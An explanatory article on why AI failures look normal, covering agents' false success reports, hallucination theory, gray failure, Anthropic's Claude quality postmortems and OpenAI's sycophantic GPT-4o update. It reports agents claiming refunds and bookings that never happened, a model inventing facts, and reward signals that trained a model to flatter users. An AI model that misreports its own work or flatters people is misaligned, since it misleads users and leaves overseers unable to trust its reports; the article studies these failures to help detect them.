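# Why AI systems are hard to debug and to trust when their failures look normal

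## What does it mean for an AI failure to look normal?

A silent failure produces no error signal that a person or a monitor acts on. All software can fail this way, but the failures of systems built on language models are unusually hard to notice because the faulty output is often a clear and polite sentence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's automated support agent whose closing message confirms a changed reservation and a refund of 686 dollars to the customer's card. The airline's database has no record of either. No program crashes, no alarm goes off, and the customer believes the matter is settled until the money fails to arrive.

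Advani calls this false success, meaning that an agent claims a task is done when the state of the system shows it is not. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands the customer over to a person. Both leave the refund unpaid, but after an honest failure somebody knows there is still work to do. How often agents produce false successes depends heavily on the setting.

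### What had to work for the message to go out

At the centre of the airline's system is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

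$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scored one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Because the model picks at random, the same question can get different answers, a property called nondeterminism. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends running each test task several times for this reason. It calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

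A model alone only produces text. An agent is a model that ordinary code, called the harness, runs in a loop with tools. Some of the text the model generates is a tool call, a structured request such as "issue a refund, this booking, this amount". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. It also keeps the conversation history and puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (the airline's refund policy, for instance), at the top of the input. The sentence about the refund and the call that would issue it are therefore separate pieces of generated text. The harness displays the sentence and executes the call, but nothing compares them unless an engineer has written a check.

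The airline's engineers could have checked all their usual tools for finding faults and seen nothing wrong. A web server answers each request with an HTTP status code, such as 200 if it handled the request or 500 if something in the server broke. The server that delivered the false confirmation would have returned 200, because the code doesn't depend on whether the message is true. The log, a file of time-stamped lines that programs write about their own operation, would show that a conversation opened and closed. The missing refund is visible in the trace, the recorded sequence of prompts, outputs and tool calls in one run, but only to someone who thinks to look for it.

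Checks before release can miss the same failure. A unit test, which automatically checks that one piece of code gives the expected result on a fixed input, might confirm that the refund function works when called, but here nothing called it. In a canary release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users first and watch for a rise in errors, but the error count doesn't include false confirmations. An evaluation scores a model or agent on a set of tasks and gives a rate rather than a single pass or fail. It can catch this failure if it grades the right thing. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

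### Why the errors come out as likely text

Most of a language model's mistakes look normal, whereas a corrupted file usually looks corrupted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on what a model can learn from a large body of text. Spelling and date formats follow patterns, so a model learns them well. A particular person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not effectively memorised it cannot infer it, and produces a correctly formatted but wrong date. When asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. His birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation gave three different titles, each believable for a computer scientist, and none had the right title or year.

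They turn the idea into a theorem by way of a simpler task: given a plausible string, decide whether it is valid or an error. Half the examples are valid text and half are random errors. Any language model can double as a classifier for this task if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid strings. Then

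$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the simpler task ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid"), and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text on the strings above the threshold. For birthdays the middle term is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is also small after pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text. With both terms small, the first term dominates, so a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays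 wrong after pretraining.

The bound assumes training text free of errors, so real conditions are probably worse. But it doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it fits its training text so poorly that $\delta$ is too large for the bound to imply any.

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for discouraging this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for these benchmarks train it to guess. A guess must be specific to earn the point, and that specificity also makes it convincing.

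Arbitrary facts are one source of these errors, but models also err when the prompt itself contains evidence for the right answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses such cases, in which a pairing that was more frequent in the training text pulls the model toward a different answer. A hurried reader is likely to expect that more familiar answer too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors across all inputs, and the other is training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. The proof gives little information about how often errors occur on the questions people actually ask. However, the same review cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so part of the problem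 may be that these signals don't reach the output.

### A wrong answer, a drifting rate, a false report

The invented birthday is the simplest kind of normal-looking failure, a single output that reads well but is wrong. The output contains the whole error, but a reader can spot it only by already knowing the answer or looking it up.

Behavioural drift, a change over time in how a system tends to respond, is harder to identify because it is visible in rates and not in any single output. Varun Raj's 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, "Why AI Systems Fail Quietly", uses a hypothetical assistant that summarises regulatory updates. If one source of new rules stopped reaching such an assistant, most of its summaries would stay correct for a while, because most rules wouldn't have changed, and the outdated ones would be as fluent as the rest. If the share of bad summaries rose from 2% to 6%, a reviewer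 who read ten at random would still find nothing wrong 54% of the time. A reviewer who did find a bad summary would learn little, since the assistant produced occasional bad summaries before anything broke.

A commentary published by O'Reilly describes another way a system can drift, in which no component is broken. An assistant retrieves documents that are relevant but incomplete, draws a conclusion consistent with them, acts on it, and stores the result where it will influence the next retrieval. Each step would pass a check on its own, but together they lead the assistant in the wrong direction. The commentary argues from how such systems are built and offers no measurements, so it can't establish how common this is. It also points out that systems change for good reasons too, so a drift detector can't assume that every change in behaviour is a fault.

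The refund message is a false report about the system's own state and belongs to neither group. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) records another such report. An agent booking flights in a web browser clicked an element, waited, and declared the step a success without taking the page snapshot that would have shown the result. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. To anyone who later opened that calendar, the events would look like independent confirmation, although they came from the same unchecked claim.

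False reports should be the easiest of these failures to catch, because a program can check them against a record of what happened, but the record isn't always enough. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examine customer-service runs that end in the correct database state, and audit what the agents did separately from what they said about company policy. An agent can reach the correct state after skipping a required policy check, and comparing its final message with the database wouldn't reveal the skipped check.

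### Who decides that an output is correct

Each of these failures gets through because nothing is available to tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a known answer, a rule or a person. The term goes back to William Howden in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" called a program non-testable when no oracle exists, or when working out the correct output is too difficult in practice.

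Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey the research since then. Their definition of the test oracle problem, now standard, is the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Formally, an oracle $D$ is a partial function from sequences of test activity (an input, then an observation) to true or false, so it may have no verdict for some sequences. They compare it with an imaginary ground truth $G$ that is always right. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. For a program that squares numbers, the rule that the output must equal the input times itself is both sound and complete, but they note that this is not possible in general.

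Barr and colleagues use the term "implicit oracles" for oracles that rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. These oracles take almost no effort to set up, and they apply to nearly any program without knowledge of what the program is for. Most automatic alarms are of this type. A failure that looks normal is one that passes every implicit oracle, so catching it takes knowledge of the particular task. For the refund, it is enough to know that a matching row must exist in the refunds table. No such short rule covers a summary of a new regulation. Two lawyers may disagree about what the summary had to include, and an oracle that could judge every summary would need to understand the regulation at least as well as the assistant should. Where no other oracle is available, a human reader has to judge the output. Only 56 of the 694 publications that Barr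 and colleagues collected deal with that case, for instance by looking for ways to reduce the reader's work.

### Gray failure, and what changes when the system writes prose

Engineers who run large computer networks knew a version of this problem before AI agents were handling refunds. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's cloud service Azure and concludes that most began with faults too subtle to detect quickly, rather than with clean crashes. In the paper's model, an observer within the system gathers information about the system's health, and a reactor starts repairs when the observer finds a fault. The users, which may be people or other programs, are outside the system. Gray failure occurs when at least one user finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. The paper traces this to differential observability, which means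 that users experience failures the system's monitors do not detect.

| | Monitor finds the system healthy | Monitor finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **User finds the system healthy** | No failure, or a latent one | Repair can start before users suffer |
| **User finds a fault** | Gray failure | Ordinary crash, repair follows |

A simple example is a server that sends a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that it is running. If the part that handles requests gets stuck but the heartbeats continue, the server looks healthy to the monitor even though customers can't use it. In one Azure case, virtual machines had severe network trouble, for instance because of a driver bug. Their heartbeats reached the monitor by a local path that avoided the faulty connection, so no repair began until a user reported the problem.

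Spare equipment, the usual defence against crashes, can make gray failure worse. Traffic is rerouted around a dead network switch, but usually not around one that silently drops some packets. If a request fans out to $m$ servers across $n$ central switches, the chance that it passes through a given switch is $1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$. With four switches and twenty servers, that chance is 99.7%, so one bad switch can slow nearly every request. Adding switches also makes it more likely that at least one will go bad.

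Much of this applies directly to language models. A status code of 200 on a false answer is much like a heartbeat from a stuck server. The difference is in the left-hand column of the table. In gray failure, the user knows that something is wrong. The airline's customer has read a confirmation and thinks all is well, and the monitor shows no problem either, so the case falls in the cell that Huang and colleagues count as no failure. It becomes a gray failure only when the card statement arrives. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls a system fail-plausible when it turns an internal error into fluent, false output. It treats this as an escalation of gray failure because the user receives a false signal, whereas a cloud customer would have noticed a missing one.

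The timing also differs. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a small hidden fault grows into a gray failure and then into a complete one, and the monitor detects it only then. A memory leak, for example, slows the program down and then stops it. A missing refund puts no strain on the database, so the agent can keep sending false confirmations until someone compares them with the records.

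## How did routine engineering changes make Claude worse for weeks?

A program can check a refund confirmation against a database, but no such record shows whether a language model is answering slightly worse than it did last month. Anthropic's Claude models declined in this way in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026. Both times the company published a postmortem, an engineering account of what broke and why it took so long to find. The models' trained weights hadn't changed. Six faults in the software around them caused the decline, and most of these began as attempts to make something faster, cheaper or tidier.

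| Fault | In place | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones |
| Token corruption | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context |
| Compiler fault | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Sometimes removed the most probable token from the draw |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Made the model reason less unless users changed a setting |
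| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn |
| Word limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Restricted how much the model wrote between tool calls |

### Requests that went to the wrong servers

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API (which lets other programs send requests to the model) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users should get equally good answers whichever chip handles their requests, so engineers have to validate each infrastructure change across many configurations.

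On 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which engineers had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

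The percentages understate how bad this was for some people, because the routing was "sticky": once a server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Suppose 0.8% of requests are misrouted and each user sends 50. If the router picked a server afresh every time, about a third of users would have at least one request misrouted, and very few would have more than two. If every request went to the same server as the first, 0.8% of users would have all 50 misrouted and the rest would have none. The real system was somewhere between these extremes. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

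So one user could truthfully report that Claude had become useless while another, using the same model for the same kind of task, saw no change. The error rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An engineer trying to confirm a complaint on Google's service would almost certainly have failed.

The token corruption was easier to recognise. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers, and a performance optimisation then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Claude might put a Thai greeting in the middle of its answer to an English question, or write code with an obvious syntax error. An implicit oracle can catch much of this, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

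Even so, the company found the extent of the problem in stages. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which the company acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had given degraded responses for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August, and blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models. These dates match the corruption on the Opus models, but the corruption on Sonnet 4 continued until 2 September, five days after engineers had rolled back the change for Opus 4.1.

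### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler fault, which has the longest history of the six, began with rounding. Claude's models compute the probabilities of possible next tokens in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which takes less memory than the usual 32-bit format but stores fewer digits. *Control MXU Floating Point Precision* (Ho, 2025) shows that the next number bf16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078125, and that 1.00390625 rounds to 1. The steps are finer for smaller numbers, but probabilities of 0.4095 and 0.4110 would still both round to roughly 0.4102.

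The part of a TPU that handles this kind of arithmetic works natively in 32 bits. To save time, XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, can convert some of the 16-bit operations to 32 bits, and its default settings allow this. Two operations in the same program may therefore use slightly different probabilities for the same token. As a simplified example, suppose one operation computes the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4110, and another then keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. If the most probable token's 16-bit value is 0.4102, the program discards that token.

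In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatch between 16 and 32 bits, and on 26 August they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed it. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

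But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in an operation called approximate top-k. Before picking a token, Claude's sampling code narrows the choice to the most likely candidates, typically those whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. This requires finding the largest values in a long list, which can be slow to do exactly on a TPU. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Google model in which exact selection took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the numbers.

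The approximate method they describe splits the list into buckets, keeps only the largest value in each bucket, and sorts the values that remain. If the best and second-best tokens happen to share a bucket, the second-best is lost. More buckets make such collisions rarer. To keep an average share $r$ of the true top $K$ values, the method needs roughly

$$B \approx \frac{K-1}{1-r}$$

buckets, which comes to 780 for 95% of the top 40. The largest value of all is never at risk, because it wins whichever bucket it lands in. (For $K=1$ the numerator is zero.) Engineers who choose this method accept some errors among the less likely tokens in return for speed, and they have good reason to think the best token is safe.

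The version of the operation that the compiler produced for Anthropic's TPUs sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after this one and on whether debugging tools were switched on. As a result, a prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and an engineer who switched on debugging tools to investigate could make the fault disappear.

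An answer produced this way could look quite ordinary to a user, because the second most likely token is usually a word that fits the sentence. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%. Without the right token, the program scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to one, which gives the runner-up a 50% chance.

Anthropic confirmed the fault on the small model Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. User complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and the company rolled back the change on that model on 12 September. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. They then switched to exact top-k because they had found during the investigation that it slowed the system less than it once had.

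### An effort setting, a cache and a sentence in a prompt

Six months later, the faults were in the harness. They affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but developers who called the models directly through the API saw no change.

The first change deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how much Claude reasons before it acts. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes this level as another input sent with the prompt, which the model has learned in training to respond to. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code used high effort by default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made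 medium the default and told users in a dialog box.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company tried start-up notices and a more visible selector, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* calls the change the wrong trade-off. The company had detected the loss of quality in its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to people using the product for difficult work.

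The caching bug was an accident. On each turn, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. To avoid processing all of it again, the server keeps a processed copy, called the prompt cache, which it discards after a period of inactivity. If a user comes back after an hour, the server has to process everything again, and this counts toward the user's usage. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, where one message after a break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

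On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to make this cheaper. When a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, keep the most recent block, and then let new reasoning build up. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning for the rest of the session. Suppose a user returned after five turns and worked for another three. The harness should have dropped the reasoning from turns one to four and kept everything from turn five onwards. Instead, it kept only the latest block with each new request. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so even the reasoning behind the current task was lost.

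Claude still had the files it had edited and the messages it had sent, but it had lost its reasons for the edits. Users saw Claude repeat itself, forget decisions and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also stopped requests from matching the cached copy, so the server had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some users separately complained that their usage limits were running out too quickly.

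Anthropic added the word limit to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, to make the new model less wordy. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time (an ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic could have foreseen some loss, because it had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

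### How the caching bug got past the checks

The caching change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. It took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The fault was hard to spot partly because, according to Anthropic, it involved the interaction of Claude Code's management of the conversation, the API, and the model's extended reasoning. The API correctly carried out an instruction to discard old reasoning, and the model gave reasonable replies to the incomplete history it received. The error was that Claude Code kept sending the instruction, which a reviewer could see only by following the behaviour across more than one code repository.

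The fault also appeared only when a session sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns, so a test that opens a session, gives Claude a task and checks the result would never trigger it. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but such sessions are normal for at least some heavy users. The programmer Simon Willison counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

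Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew which changes to examine and hasn't reported how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug shipped.

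### Why the complaints looked like noise

Every popular product draws complaints, and a language model gives users more cause than most because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. In early August 2025 and again in early March 2026, Anthropic's staff found it hard to distinguish users' reports of problems with Claude from this normal variation. They opened the 2025 investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In 2026 they began investigating in early March, and the last fault was gone on 20 April.

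Overlapping faults made the pattern of complaints harder to interpret. In the last days of August 2025, all three of that summer's faults were active, each on its own set of models and platforms. In late March and early April 2026, a Claude Code user on default settings could have both reduced effort and disappearing reasoning. Fixing one fault removed some complaints and left others, so it was difficult to tell whether the fix had worked. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as found and resolved. Three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and the postmortem of 17 September described three faults.

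The evaluations didn't settle the question in either year. Before a release in 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Anthropic says these missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may run the program, read the error message and fix the line. The evaluation records a success, even though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault in 0.8% of requests, or a 3% drop on one test, is easy to miss amid the ordinary variation between runs.

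This is differential observability, except that many customers weren't sure what they had seen either. A week before the 2026 postmortem, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported a theory that Claude hadn't declined, and that users had simply become used to it and begun to notice flaws. Others suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save computing power. The company denied this and pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting. The article appeared on 16 April, six days after Anthropic fixed the caching bug and the same day it introduced the word limit.

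Anthropic's explanations also changed over time, which damaged trust separately from the faults themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied nothing was wrong, then presented some changes as improvements for users, and finally admitted three errors. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had been less than open, and said the problems had specific technical causes that it had now fully documented.

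Users' reports eventually led engineers to the causes, and Anthropic credits them in both postmortems. The useful reports were specific. "Claude got worse" could describe any of the six faults, but a Thai word in an English answer or an agent that forgets its plan after the user takes a break fits very few. In 2025, however, engineers often couldn't look at the conversation behind a complaint, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit when staff can read what users write, especially if the user hasn't submitted the exchange as feedback. The controls protect customers, but they also kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

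### What one user's logs could prove

Some users had their own evidence, because Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the GitHub user benvanik (2026) published an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. It tracks how the agent worked, which is easier to measure than whether its code was good.

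| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits code without reading it first is more likely to break something, so these figures are worrying. But they don't fit the official timeline well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort and over a month before the caching bug. The symptoms in the analysis may still match the three causes in the postmortem closely, as InfoQ judges they do.

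The earlier decline has two obvious possible causes. One, which the postmortem leaves out, is "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, said in reply to the analysis that Opus 4.6 had launched with it on 9 February and that it tends to work better than a fixed limit on reasoning. He also rejected the analysis's main hypothesis, that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning when it began hiding it from users, and said that hiding it affected only the display.

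The other possible cause is a change in the user's own work. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in the second, and in March the user was running many more agents at once across ten projects. A different mix of tasks could change how often an agent needs to read before editing. Another headline figure, from a script that caught Claude trying to stop work early 173 times after 8 March and never before, is even weaker evidence because the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour. The logs are good evidence that something changed in these sessions, but they do little to identify the cause.

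Cherny had better evidence in another case, where a user had submitted sessions through the feedback command. He read five transcripts and saw that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the default setting as the cause. Claude had generated no reasoning at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment company's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and said the team was investigating. Five transcripts were too few to show how common the problem was, but he could use them to distinguish between two explanations, which he could not have done with thousands of general complaints.

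### Would the 2025 remedies have caught the 2026 faults?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that can distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this was in place by March 2026, but the results would have been mixed even if all of it had been.

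More sensitive evaluations would have helped most with the word limit. An evaluation that showed the 3% drop existed by April, but engineers ran it only after the complaints. If they had run it before the release, they would probably have held the instruction back. Better measurement would have helped less with the effort setting, because the company already knew that medium effort gave somewhat worse results and chose it anyway. A test set weighted towards long, difficult engineering tasks might have changed that decision by showing a larger loss.

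Continuous evaluation in production would most likely have missed the caching bug. It was meant to catch faults like the routing error, which appear when real servers handle real traffic. An evaluation that sends requests straight to the API skips the Claude Code harness, where the bug was. One that runs through Claude Code would have caught the bug only if someone had thought to have it leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and inference layer were unaffected, which left engineers with less to search. The 2025 monitoring may have helped with this, although the company doesn't credit the earlier remedies.

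The promise about user reports seems to have held up best. By 2026, users could submit a session with a command, and engineers could read the full transcript with the user's permission. This sped up diagnosis after someone complained, but for weeks customers were still the ones finding the faults.

The 2026 remedies deal more directly with the product. Anthropic says that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that its automated code reviewer will have access to more repositories. The company will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, with ablations to measure the effect of each line. It will also give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and roll them out gradually.

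These measures deal directly with the word limit, but two of them only partly address the caching bug. Using the public version would have removed the internal queuing experiment, but staff missed the bug in that version too because of the display change. The longer trial applies only if somebody recognises that a change could affect intelligence, and the engineers who wrote the caching change described it as an efficiency improvement.

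Faults of this kind kept appearing in the same part of the product. *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reviews a release from 9 September 2026 with 53 updates, including fixes to prompt caching and to resuming large sessions. Ishikawa says most of the release addressed problems that are hard to notice during long work sessions.

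## How can training change a model's behaviour while its test results look good?

The faults in Claude's serving and product code did not change the trained weights, so each one was in code that an engineer could read. Training changes the weights, which are billions of numbers that contain no readable instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described two cases in which training changed how its models behaved and the usual tests did not detect a problem. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. From November 2025, a series of newer models mentioned goblins more and more often.

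### A reward for being liked

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

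OpenAI makes such an update from a pretrained model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal might score whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward for a response $y$ is a weighted sum

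$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from signal $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The April update added a signal that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks about the cereal cafe and the model generates two answers, one candid and one flattering. The main reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs-up signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to one, the totals in this invented example are:

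| Weight of the thumbs-up signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets a higher total score than the candid one once the thumbs-up weight passes about 0.29, although no individual score has changed. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one team adds the thumbs-up signal at a weight of 0.2, and another adds a second signal that scores these answers the same way, also at 0.2. Each team tests its change alone and finds that the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes in place, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher.

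Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, where engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial. The company initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published this assessment a week after the launch, without the weights or an ablation, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from the internal review, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

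Preference training normally uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs-up clicks, and that the resulting reward was too easy to exploit. He also reports researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Someone asking about their own business plan, for example, has a stake in the answer that a hired rater wouldn't have.

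### Four reviews and a launch

Before releasing an update, OpenAI reviewed it in four ways.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
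| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of real users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety evaluations were a poor substitute because they mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model, while sycophancy can affect users who aren't misusing it.

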